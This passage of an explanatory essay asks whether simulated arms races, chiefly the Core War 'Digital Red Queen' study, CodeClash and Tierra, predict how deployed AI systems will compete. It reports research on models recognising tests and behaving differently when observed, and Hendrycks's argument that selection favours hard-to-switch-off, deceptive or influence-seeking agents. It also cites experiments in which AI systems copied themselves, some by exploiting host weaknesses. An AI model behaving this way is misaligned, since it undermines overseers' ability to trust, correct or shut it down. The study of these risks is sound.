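# Whether simulated adversarial arms races predict how real AI systems will compete with one another

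## What a simulated arms race is and what it could predict

A simulated arms race is a closed computer environment in which researchers or an algorithm repeatedly change a group of competitors so that new versions can beat the others. The competitors may be a few lines of code, game-playing programs, or AI systems like those that companies now sell. Researchers can study how the competitors adapt while keeping them contained and recording every move. Some researchers also hope to predict how AI systems will compete outside the simulation, because companies, governments and private users are deploying more of them, and some will end up competing with one another.

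Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model write and rewrite small programs that try to crash one another inside a virtual computer, in the game Core War. Over many rounds, programs from separate runs came to behave more alike on average. Commenting on the study in the newsletter *Import AI 440*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "the world is going to look a lot like Core Wars", with millions of AI agents competing in fields from cybersecurity to economics. As is usual in such cases, a pattern in a simulation prompted a claim about the real world. Whether the claim follows depends on how strong it is and how closely the simulation resembles the part of the world in question.

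### The basic terms

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text plausibly, which includes answering questions and writing code. It becomes an agent when someone gives it the means to act. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a pair, $a = (m, h)$, where $m$ is the model and $h$ is the "harness" around it: memory, tools, skills, prompts and workflows. Under this definition, changing either part changes the agent, so a company can create a new variant by rewriting a prompt as well as by training a new model.

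Fitness is the score that decides which variants stay and which leave copies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used money as this score. Twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. Each agent began with 1,000 units and earned 100 for every answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers were free, but every token of output (a word or a piece of one) cost one unit. An agent whose balance fell below zero dropped out, and the model wrote a replacement by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

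Agents in both markets were under heavy financial pressure. At the start they answered 37% of questions correctly, so where errors cost money, the average agent lost about 215 units a round (100 minus 63% of 500). Where tokens cost money, the average agent used about 309 tokens per answer and lost about 209 units a round. At either rate, an agent would use up 1,000 units in the fifth round.

A lineage is a line of descent in which each version derives from an earlier one. Every replacement in this experiment had a single parent, so Pilgrim and colleagues could trace each final agent back to one of the twenty founders. When errors cost money, an average of 5.1 founding lineages survived to the end. When tokens cost money, the average was 1.3, and in eight of the ten runs all the final agents descended from a single founder.

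Coevolution needs two or more parties, each of which changes what selection favours in the others as it adapts. The agents did not coevolve, because they did not trade or talk, and one agent's answer had no effect on the value of another's. *Less Is More*, an article on microbial communities, retells the classic example from Darwin's 1862 book *Fertilisation of Orchids*. An orchid in Madagascar holds its nectar in a spur about 30 centimetres long, and Darwin inferred that the island must have a moth with a tongue nearly as long. Plants with long spurs do well because a moth that has to push deep into the flower pollinates it better. Since a longer tongue lets a moth reach the nectar with less effort, selection favours long-tongued moths too, and both spurs and tongues lengthen.

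Sometimes adaptation on one side cancels adaptation on the other. Biologists call this Red Queen dynamics, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarises the hypothesis, which goes back to the biologist Leigh Van Valen: species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, yet their average fitness does not change. Similarly, a spam filter may block the same share of spam as last year even though both the filter and the spam have changed a great deal, so a flat score is not evidence that adaptation has stopped.

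In self-play, a developer creates this moving target by training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. Kumar and colleagues list checkers, backgammon, Go, chess and StarCraft II among the games in which the method has worked. Zong and colleagues describe how the StarCraft program AlphaStar trained in a league that included its own past versions and "exploiters" that targeted its weaknesses. The past versions were there to keep it from forgetting how to beat old strategies.

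In parallel adaptation, many lineages change at the same time while they interact. *PopuLoRA* (2026) gives a small example. It trains a population of "teacher" models that set problems alongside a population of "student" models that try to solve them. At times the teachers' problems were too hard, but then the students caught up, and the lead repeatedly alternated between the two populations. The Core War study instead followed a single line of champions, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that microbial communities and modern cybersecurity look more like many populations adapting at once.

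### Three strengths of prediction

Suppose a researcher simulates a nightly online auction for parking spaces, in which ten programs bid until a fixed closing time. After each simulated night, slightly altered copies of the two best programs replace the two worst. The researcher runs the simulation 50 times with different starting programs. In 41 runs, most of the programs end up bidding in the last second, though nobody programmed them to do so. The program leading on the final night is different in almost every run.

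The researcher has shown that last-second bidding can arise from copying and selection alone. This is a possibility result, a finding that something can happen under stated conditions, and a single run would have been enough to establish it. A pattern prediction goes further and claims how events will generally unfold, without specifying winners or dates. An example is the prediction that bids in real parking auctions with a fixed close will cluster near the end. The 41 runs give this some support, provided that real bidders and auctions resemble the simulated ones in the ways that affect when people bid. If the city extends the auction by five minutes after every late bid, bidders no longer gain an advantage by waiting, and there is no longer a reason to expect the pattern.

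A specific forecast names the system that will prevail, or where or when it will do so. An example is a forecast that a certain company's bidding program will hold most of the city-centre spaces by spring. The simulation gives no support to this forecast, because it did not include that company's program, and the winner among the programs it did include changed from run to run.

The phrase "pattern prediction" comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. His Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), uses the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can collect those facts, so nobody can predict the result this way, but anyone who knows the rules can tell what kinds of moves to expect. Markets have the same problem in a worse form.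 Their outcomes depend on how the participants are connected as well as on what each one is like, so averages over the participants cannot replace the missing details.

Hayek also insisted that a pattern prediction must be able to fail, which is a useful test for claims about AI. The claim that systems developed by separate companies will come to behave more alike passes this test, but the claim that AI systems will adapt to one another can hardly turn out false.

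The arithmetic market shows that selection can change how a population of agents behaves even when the agents aren't acting strategically. Where errors cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Where tokens cost money, token use fell from 309 to 160 per answer and accuracy fell to 10%, although that market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy. Short answers tended to be wrong, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Strategy can't explain these results, because Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents the payment rule and gave them no feedback or memory. Instead, agents with prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" lasted longer.

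This result challenges the view that harmful drift requires a scheming agent, but it doesn't show how often such drift happens in real markets. Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model, and they describe their task, market rules and way of producing variants as simple and unrealistic. They add that poor performers seem less likely to succeed where customers check the work, though in some fields customers cannot check or do not bother.

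### What must match for a finding to transfer

Transfer is the holding of a finding from one setting in another. A possibility result needs little: the stated conditions have to occur somewhere. For a pattern to transfer from a simulation to deployed AI systems, five things have to match at least roughly:

- who the opponents are;
- what winning pays;
- how variants arise and how copying works;
- who selects;
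- whether the agents behave the same way in both settings.

A system trained against its own ancestors learns to beat those ancestors, but deployed systems also meet other companies' products, outdated software, and people. Hayek remarked that competition produces certain results only among a fairly large number of participants, so a simulation with two competitors may be a poor guide to competition among many.

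How competitors are scored can determine whether an arms race develops at all. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), two factions, Red and Blue, act under rules that a language model revises from generation to generation. When Red's score counted only its own achievements, thirty generations of selection led Red to gather resources for its own projects instead of obstructing Blue, and the two factions' scores were almost uncorrelated (+0.088). When each faction's score was its lead over the other, the two settled into trading small leads. The setups differed in more than scoring, because Blue stayed fixed in the first and evolved in the second, and the first result rests on two runs. Still, that result is plausible, because selecting for a higher Red score does not favour damaging Blue when the damage adds nothing to that score.

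The way new variants are produced also affects the direction of change. Pilgrim and colleagues checked for this with a control that had no payments and in which agents dropped out at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs the rise was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the model tends to write a more elaborate prompt when asked to vary one, whatever the market pays for. Outside the laboratory, engineers retrain models, customers edit prompts and firms imitate a rival's features. Each of these processes makes some changes more likely than others, so a simulation that produces variants differently may drift in a different direction.

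Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two kinds of selection in *Evolvable AI*. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control which AI systems reproduce, as a farmer decides which cows will have calves. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and no human controls reproduction, as when bacteria in a hospital survive a course of antibiotics. Simulations tend to fall between the two, because a researcher writes the selection rule but nobody picks the winners by hand.

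The last condition is hardly an issue for Core War, where a warrior is a short piece of code that runs the same way wherever the virtual machine is, but language-model agents can often recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and asked them which were which. It measured their answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model did best within each company's family of closed models. A model that recognises a simulation may behave better in it than outside, or it may behave worse because nothing there has consequences.

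Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they then behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites evidence that the effect on behaviour is often small. Sheshadri and colleagues found a "compliance gap" (a difference in how readily a model complies when it believes it is being observed) above 1 percent in only five of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues found that models' stated awareness of a test had limited effect on what they did. Researchers therefore have to check, for each simulation with language-model agents, whether recognising the test changes the agents' behaviour.

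### Three positions

The most confident view is that simulated arms races show what is coming. Clark expects competition among deployed agents to produce sustained, broad evolution of AI systems and the tools around them. *Digital Red Queen*, a web page by Sakana AI, the company behind the Core War study, makes a milder claim, that high-level insights from simulation "could help inform" expectations about language models in the real world.

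The philosopher Maarten Boudry is the main advocate of a rival view, that people breed real AI systems. He writes in *What Does AI Want?* that today's systems have been under "total domestication" for their entire existence, so a simulation of competition in the wild models something that is not happening to them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that human control will last.

The remaining position is that designers' choices mostly determine what these simulations produce. *Self-Concern Across Scales*, a paper on embodied AI, notes that the parameters of an evolutionary simulation and the criteria for scoring fitness are "chosen by designers". On this view, when programs in a sandbox converge or fight, the result mainly reflects the scoring rule, the opponents and the starting material, and different choices could have produced a different one.

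## The Core War experiments with language models

The Core War study prompted Clark's prediction. How much of its simulated arms race came from the competition, and how much from the way the researchers set it up, depends on details of the game, the search procedure and the test.

### The game

Core War is a programming game that A. K. Dewdney introduced in *Scientific American* in 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, and don't intervene during the match. A simulated computer runs the warriors side by side until only one is still running or time is up.

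The computer's memory, the core, usually has 8,000 cells and is circular, so the last cell is next to the first. Each cell holds one instruction in Redcode, a language with about twenty basic commands, such as copy, add, compare and jump. A warrior starts with one process, a pointer to the cell the computer will execute next for that warrior. The computer repeatedly executes one instruction for each warrior in turn.

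All code and data share one memory, and any warrior can overwrite any cell, including those that hold its rival's code. The usual weapon is DAT, an instruction that ends whichever process executes it. A warrior dies when its last process ends.

Common strategies include bombing, replication and scanning. A bomber writes DATs at intervals around the core, and one may eventually land in the rival's path. A replicator copies itself to several places so that it can survive the loss of one copy. A scanner probes the core to locate the rival before striking, which uses fewer bombs but takes longer. The smallest replicator, known as an imp, is the single instruction `MOV 0, 1`, which copies itself into the next cell. The process then executes the copy, and by repeating this it moves around the core.

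A warrior can also split into many processes, up to 8,000 in this study. They share the warrior's turns, so each one runs more slowly, but the rival has to stop them all.

A small change to a warrior's code can reverse the result of a battle, and the starting positions also affect the result. Kumar and colleagues therefore averaged the results of each battle over 20 matches with random starting positions. Each match lasted up to 80,000 steps.

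### From one champion to the next

Their algorithm, Digital Red Queen, starts from a single warrior, $w_0$. In the first round it searches for a warrior $w_1$ that does well against $w_0$. In the second it searches for a $w_2$ that does well in a core containing both $w_0$ and $w_1$, and so on. If $C_t$ stands for all the warriors from $w_0$ up to the champion of the previous round, then the champion of round $t$ is

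$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Fitness}(w \mid C_t)\big].$$

This warrior has the highest fitness, averaged over random starts, in a battle with everything in $C_t$. In practice, the search only approximates this maximum.

Earlier champions remain as opponents, unchanged, for much the same reason that AlphaStar trained against its own past versions. The task therefore changes less with each round, because the newest champion is one of two opponents in round 2 but would be one of twenty in round 20. Kumar and colleagues also ran versions with a shorter history, whose length they call $K$. With $K = 1$ each new warrior faces only the previous champion, and with $K = 3$ the last three.

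Fitness depends on how long a warrior lives and on how many others are alive at the same time:

$$\text{Fitness}(w_i) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau}$$

Here $N$ is the number of warriors, $T$ is the number of steps, and $A^i_\tau$ is 1 if warrior $i$ is alive at step $\tau$ and 0 if it is dead. At each step, the living warriors split $N/T$ points equally.

In a battle between two warriors that lasts 80,000 steps, each earns 1/80,000 of a point per step while both are alive, and a sole survivor earns 2/80,000 per step. If one dies halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5, with 0.5 from the first half and 1 from the second. If it dies after a tenth of the battle, the scores are 0.1 and 1.9. If neither dies, they tie at 1 each.

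The formula does not depend on which warrior kills the others, so in a core with several warriors, one that merely survives while two others destroy each other gains as much as one that destroys them both.

To find each new champion, the algorithm uses MAP-Elites, a search method that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. A simple search that always keeps the best program so far tends to get stuck, because the route to a much better program often leads through worse ones. MAP-Elites avoids this by sorting programs into a grid according to how they behave, and letting each compete only with others in the same cell. In this study one axis of the grid was the number of processes a warrior started and the other was the amount of memory it touched. The search repeats four steps:

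1. Pick a warrior at random from the grid.
2. Have the language model alter it.
3. Run the altered warrior in battle and record its fitness and behaviour.
4. Put it in the cell for that behaviour if the cell is empty or if it is fitter than the current occupant.

A warrior whose single process covers half the core therefore never has to beat one with 500 processes in a small area, and the search can later build on either. When Kumar and colleagues merged the grid into one cell, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

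GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, modified the warriors. Its prompt contained a short manual for Redcode, some example programs, the warrior to be changed and an instruction to change it in ways that could improve its performance. The prompt did not include the warrior's battle results. Kumar and colleagues write that the algorithm could use random edits instead, but most random edits break a Redcode program, so using a model trained on code makes the search much faster. In preliminary tests, larger models did not do significantly better.

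### What the runs produced

Kumar and colleagues first measured what the model could do without an arms race. A warrior written straight from the manual beat, on average, 1.7% of human-written programs. Eight such warriors included a winner against 22.1% of them. The researchers then ran a separate 1,000-iteration search against each of 294 human programs. Together, the resulting specialists beat 89.1% of these programs and beat or tied 283 (96.3%).

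Part of that jump comes from the number of attempts, since each specialist was the product of a thousand tries against a known target. On its own, the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of the human programs, which suggests that most were adapted to exploit one opponent.

For the arms race, the researchers ran the algorithm for many rounds from each of 96 human-written starting warriors, then tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human programs that had played no part in the search. A warrior's generality is the share of these programs that it beats or ties. Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length, even when each new warrior faced only the previous champion. One evolved warrior shown in the study beat 254 of the human programs (80.13%) and tied 14, for a generality of 84.54%.

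In the grids, the fittest warriors on average started many processes and touched little memory. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread widely through the core did better. Kumar and colleagues treat these averages as only a rough guide to what made a warrior strong, because a fitness of 1.2 is harder to achieve against strong opponents than against weak ones.

A longer history also reduced cycles, in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There were 77% fewer with $K = 10$ than with $K = 1$, so the amount of cycling depended partly on a setting that the researchers chose. A likely reason is that a warrior that has to beat only the latest champion can do so with a trick that fails against the previous one.

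Digital Red Queen also tried to predict generality without running any battles. It converted each warrior's source code into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model, which places similar texts close together, and fitted a linear regression to those numbers. On warriors it had not seen, the regression reached an $R^2$ of 0.461, so it accounted for about 46% of the variation in generality. That is a substantial share for a method that never executes the code, since measuring a warrior's generality directly takes 317 battles. However, the regression was fitted and tested only on warriors that Digital Red Queen produced, so it may do worse on programs written by another model or by people.

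### How far the convergence finding goes

The finding that attracted the most attention is that separate runs came to resemble one another. Kumar and colleagues profiled each warrior by its fitness scores against all 317 human programs. The spread of these profiles across the 96 runs shrank as the rounds went on, while the spread of the source code, measured with the same kind of embedding, stayed about constant. They compare this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately and by different routes.

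Profiles also changed less from round to round within each run, but this was partly expected because the set of opponents changes less and less. The convergence between runs is harder to explain, because the runs started with different warriors, and warriors from different runs never fought each other.

The convergence is weak: it does not appear in every run and is detectable only when many runs are pooled. Kumar and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the data, and on that curve full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

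A profile also records a warrior's results, not its methods. If one warrior bombed and another replicated, but both beat the same human programs by the same margins, their profiles would be identical. The evolved warriors in the study's example battles do use quite different strategies. The warriors converged in how well they did against each opponent, which is a narrower result than converging on a strategy.

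Even so, lineages with different ancestors became more alike, and selection in battle is only one possible cause. Every run used the same mutating model and the same instructions. If GPT-4.1 mini tends to write a certain kind of warrior when asked to improve one, its edits would push all 96 lineages toward that kind, whatever the battles rewarded. Something similar may have happened in the arithmetic market, where accuracy rose somewhat even when agents dropped out at random.

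A control without selection would separate the two explanations. The same model would edit the same warriors for as many rounds, but the outcome of the battles would not affect which ones survive. Kumar and colleagues report no such run. They varied the history length and removed the grid, but every run used selection. They also don't report a run of many rounds against an unchanging opponent. Each round started from the earlier champions, so later warriors had been edited more, and some of the rise in generality may come from the longer search.

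The closest thing to the missing control comes from outside Core War. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so there was no selection. The programs were written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid, with instructions such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward". The researchers counted how many different programs and how many different skeletons each chain of mutations contained. A skeleton is a program's structure with the details blanked out, so changing "left" to "right" gives a new program with the same skeleton.

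They ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 skeletons in 300 steps. Some chains eventually alternated between two programs. Under ordinary random mutation, chains from the same starting points visited about 143 skeletons each, so the model left many reachable skeletons unexplored. A language model can therefore narrow a search even without competition.

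The amount of narrowing varied widely. The instruction "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 skeletons per chain, while asking for "exploratory modifications" led to 140. Among seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 never left its first skeleton in one run, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on visited up to 225. The comparison between models is less reliable because each model ran only once with each of four instructions.

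The experiment by Gurkan and colleagues shows that researchers cannot assume the mutating model is neutral, but it does not establish that the Core War result is a habit of the model. Gurkan and colleagues tested whether a chain keeps returning to the same code, while the Core War study tested whether separate runs grow alike. A chain can keep returning to code that differs from the code in other chains. They also measured only code, and the Core War runs did not converge in their code. They suggest that selection may sometimes mask a model's tendency to repeat itself, but leave open how the two interact. They did not test GPT-4.1 mini.

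A second follow-up, *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026), reran the Digital Red Queen code in Core War with four newer language models. In the first condition, each model worked alone. In the second, four copies of the same model searched side by side and exchanged champions after every round. In the third, the four different models did this together. All three conditions used about the same total number of language model calls. The figures below are the average peak generality on a set of human-written programs.

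| Mutating model | Alone | With three copies of itself | With the three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.825 | 0.850 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.767 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.650 | 0.538 | 0.700 |

All four models performed best in mixed groups, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For Claude Haiku 4.5 working alone, the standard deviation was 0.141. Donaghy and Rastogi work for Gensyn, which develops the network software the groups ran on.

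The results for range of behaviour are clearer. A model working alone filled 63.0% of the cells in the behaviour grid. Four copies of one model, with their grids pooled, filled 59.0%, and four different models filled 80.6%. Only the different models widened the range, which supports the suspicion that 96 runs with one model share some of that model's blind spots. However, Donaghy and Rastogi did not measure whether runs with different models become more alike over the rounds, which a test of the convergence finding would require.

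### Opponents that do not adapt

The evidence for the rise in generality is stronger than the evidence for the convergence. The 317 human programs had no influence on the search, so it could not have tailored a warrior to their weaknesses. A warrior that does well against them can therefore handle unfamiliar opponents, including ones built on strategies that its ancestors may never have used.

But the human programs used to measure generality are fixed texts from public collections. A program that loses to an evolved warrior plays the same way next time, whereas its author, given the chance, would study the loss and rewrite it. Generality therefore measures how well a warrior does against unfamiliar opponents that don't adapt. It bears on how a piece of software copes with an attacker it has never met, but much less on how it copes with the same attacker in their twentieth encounter.

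Generality counts ties as well as wins, so a warrior that survived every battle without killing anything would have perfect generality. The strongest example got nearly all of its score from wins, but an average that combines wins and ties does not show how the other warriors got theirs.

In the algorithm's arms race, each new champion adapts to the old ones, but the old ones do not change, so no warrior ever faces an opponent that has adapted to it and can adapt again.

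### Tournaments in which both sides revise their code

In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) built a contest in which both sides adapt. Two language-model agents each maintain a program over a 15-round tournament. Each round begins with an edit phase, in which each agent has up to 30 turns to read files, run tests and change its code. The two programs then play each other 1,000 times, and the one that wins more games wins the round. Both agents receive the logs, but neither sees the other's code. They remember nothing from earlier rounds except what they have written in their own files.

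The contest had six arenas, including Core War, poker, a tank battle and a snake game. Eight models took part, and each of the 28 possible pairs played ten tournaments in each arena, or 1,680 in all. A losing program stayed in the tournament and the same model revised it, so the contest had no selection of the kind that Digital Red Queen uses.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall and was well ahead in Core War, but it came fourth at poker, where GPT-5 led. Under the standard formula for Elo ratings, which are used in chess, GPT-5 would be expected to beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 88% of poker tournaments. Using the Core War results to predict the poker winner would therefore have given the wrong answer, even though the models, editing rules and number of rounds were the same. A cruder forecast, such as that Qwen3 Coder, the weakest model overall, would do badly in every arena, would have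 done better, since it finished in the bottom three in all of them.

The agents adapted poorly to defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. For o3, an OpenAI model, the figures were 65% and 26%. Yang and colleagues read this as an inability to reconsider a failing strategy. Some of the drop would occur anyway, because an agent that has just lost is more likely than usual to face a strong opponent. Other evidence supports their reading, though. The researchers had GPT-5 examine the agents' work, after checking its judgements against those of three human readers. For every model except the two Claude models, more than 65% of rounds contained edits with no basis in the logs or in any test. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked its changes in most rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about one in five.

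Giving the agents their opponent's code did not help much. In Core War tournaments between three of the models, each could read the program its opponent had used in the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99.3% of rounds, and its win rate fell by 1.8 points. GPT-5 looked in 12.8% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points. With only 30 tournaments these changes may be noise, but the results give no sign that the agents could turn knowledge of a rival into an advantage. Both sides in CodeClash changed constantly, but much of the change was not a response to the opponent, which makes it a weaker example of an arms race than its design suggests, at least with models from 2025.

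The agents' code also became more varied. Yang and colleagues compared the programs a model wrote in ten tournaments of the snake game against the same opponent. For GPT-5, average similarity fell from 0.409 in the first round to 0.163 in the fifteenth, on a scale where 1 means identical text. This is compatible with the Core War study, in which code stayed varied while results converged. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the snake programs came to play alike. Files that agents edit independently for 15 rounds will also tend to become less similar anyway.

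In a further test, agents tried to climb a ladder of human-written programs, ordered from weakest to strongest, revising their code as they went. The Core War ladder had 264 programs, and the ladder for RobotRumble, a game of robot battles, had 58. No model reached the top of either. Most attempts ended because the agent failed to win the last of its seven rounds against an opponent, not because it lost most of the rounds. Here too, the human programs did not change.

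The number of competitors also affected the results. In Core War tournaments with six agents, the winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% with two agents. The average winner took 28.6% of the points instead of 78.0%. Yang and colleagues describe the larger contests as far more volatile, but some of that volatility would be expected simply from having more agents. If each round's winner were chosen at random, the winner would change five times out of six with six agents and half the time with two. An equal share of the points would be 16.7% with six agents and 50% with two, so relative to an equal share, winners did slightly better in the six-agent tournaments.

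## The case that simulations show what is coming

The Core War experiments are small, and their clearest result concerns opponents that never adapted. People who expect deployed AI systems to follow a similar course therefore rely on a broader argument. They hold that natural selection works in much the same way in any material, so behaviour it has produced in simple digital worlds will probably appear among AI systems too.

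### How much each author claims

Kumar and colleagues make the most modest claims. They think language-model systems will probably develop Red Queen dynamics as companies deploy more of them, and expect an artificial testbed to offer "critical insights into how such races might unfold". They name no winning strategies and say only that the core ideas could "in principle" transfer to cybersecurity or markets.

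Clark goes much further, under the heading "where Core Wars goes, so does the world". He expects agents to optimise themselves against competitive criteria, and this pressure to improve AI systems alongside the work of human developers. The warriors contain no language model, although his summary describes them as agents that each call on one. The model that edited them also never changed, so the experiment is closer to an arms race in software that AI writes than to one among AI systems.

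Müller and colleagues make a conditional claim. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They write that where such systems reproduce outside human control, selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation". This is a pattern prediction, and they hope it will never be tested. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, their main recommendation is that human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be "absolute and complete". If governments achieved that and no parasites appeared, the prediction would be neither confirmed nor refuted.

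### The argument from selection

The argument behind all these claims has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Selection acts on any population whose members vary, resemble their predecessors and leave unequal numbers of copies.
2. Deployed AI systems will form such populations.
3. Similar pressures produce similar functions, whatever the implementation.
4. Broad patterns from simulated arms races will therefore appear among deployed AI systems.

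Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the fullest case that natural selection will act on AI. He argues that AI will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection. Agents will vary because companies, armies and private users will adapt them to different tasks. New versions will resemble old ones, even when trained from scratch, because developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments. And some agents will leave more copies than others because users adopt them and competitors imitate them.

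Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next and makes no reference to genes. In its usual form it reads

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z_i$ is the trait of individual $i$, $w_i$ is the number of copies it leaves, $\bar w$ is the average of $w_i$, and $\Delta z_i$ is the difference in the trait between the individual and its copies. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes during copying.

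Suppose that 40 of 100 shopping agents ask their owners before paying and 60 pay at once. Over a year, each agent that asks leaves one copy and each agent that pays at once leaves two. The share that pays at once rises from 60% to 75% (120 of 160), and the whole rise comes from the first term, selection. Now suppose developers alter one in five of the copies that would have paid at once, so that they ask first. Selection still adds 15 percentage points, but the second term is now −15, so the share stays at 60%.

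The equation holds for every population, so the claim that selection acts wherever Lewontin's three conditions hold is very secure. The claim is also weak, because it doesn't identify which traits lead to more copies and it applies to a dairy herd as well as to wild cattle. AI systems arguably meet the conditions already, but they would meet them even if people made every decision about which systems to copy.

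Hendrycks also argues that selection is dangerous because it tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will generally do better. An agent that is harder to switch off than another is more likely to remain in use. He expects separate lines of AI to acquire several such traits independently, including seeming useful, preserving themselves and gaining influence.

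One of Hendrycks's own examples shows that these advantages are not always decisive. He describes Chrome displacing Internet Explorer as a case of evolution outside biology. As he notes, Microsoft had made Internet Explorer necessary for some websites and prevented users from removing it. Being hard to remove is much the same advantage that he predicts for AI agents, and it may have delayed Internet Explorer's decline, but people still stopped using the browser because it was slow, insecure and incompatible with newer sites.

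The prediction about parasites and cheats requires not only Lewontin's conditions but also that AI systems reproduce without people choosing which ones do. Boudry thinks developers still control that choice too closely. In their April 2026 paper, as The Brighter Side of News reports in *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and colleagues wrote that no known agent was capable of full self-replication. By July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves, some without explicit prompting and others by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The experiments demonstrate copying, but nobody has shown that some variants spread at the expense of others over many generations.

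*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) accepts the distinction between breeding and open evolution but points out that regulators have no measurable threshold for when a system has moved from one to the other. It proposes assessing the whole system around a model, not just the model's own capabilities.

### Parasites in Tierra

The best evidence that selection can produce exploitation without a designer comes from Tierra, a virtual computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built more than thirty years ago. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a block of memory, the "soup", with room for about 60,000 instructions. Programs in the soup take turns using the processor. When the soup is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs, beginning mostly with old ones and those that make many errors. Bits flip at random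 in the soup and during copying. Programs that copy themselves quickly and avoid the reaper leave more copies, without any score to rank them.

Ray wrote the first program himself. It had 80 instructions and could only reproduce. It located its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of that size and copied itself there. It found its own parts by searching for markers, short patterns in the code. Tierra stops programs from overwriting one another but lets any program read and execute another's code.

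The first parasites could arise from a single flipped bit in instruction 42 of the ancestor, which turns the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measures its length as 45 instead of 80, and its offspring lack the copying routine. Such an offspring cannot reproduce alone, but when it searches for the missing marker near a complete program, it finds the neighbour's routine and executes it. It also has less code to copy. Parasites typically emerged within the first few million instructions of a run.

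Other adaptations followed:

- **Resistance.** Some programs of 79 instructions eliminated the 45-instruction parasite when Ray put them together. Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally got past this defence.
- **Hyper-parasites.** These programs turned the theft around. When a parasite executed their copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and replaced its record of its own location and size. From then on, that processor copied the hyper-parasite. The ordinary parasites died out.
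- **Cooperation.** Programs of 61 instructions then spread. They could reproduce only next to similar programs, which caught and passed on one another's jumps through the code.
- **Cheats.** Programs of only 27 instructions settled between the cooperators and captured control as it passed from one to the next.

This sequence took about a billion instructions. Ray made parasitism possible by letting programs execute each other's code, but he wrote no parasite. He had written the ancestor to debug the simulator, without considering how it might evolve.

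Tierra supports the prediction about uncontrolled AI better than Digital Red Queen, the Core War study, does. Ray argued that organisms cannot invent their own fitness function when the simulator sets one in advance, and that artificial selection can therefore never be as creative as natural selection. By that standard, Digital Red Queen uses artificial selection, because a formula scores every warrior and an algorithm selects which to keep.

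### Resistance in Avida

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, gives researchers more control. Its programs also copy themselves with errors, but they can earn extra processor time by performing tasks, such as computing a logical function of two numbers (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013, *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*). The researchers choose the tasks and the rewards.

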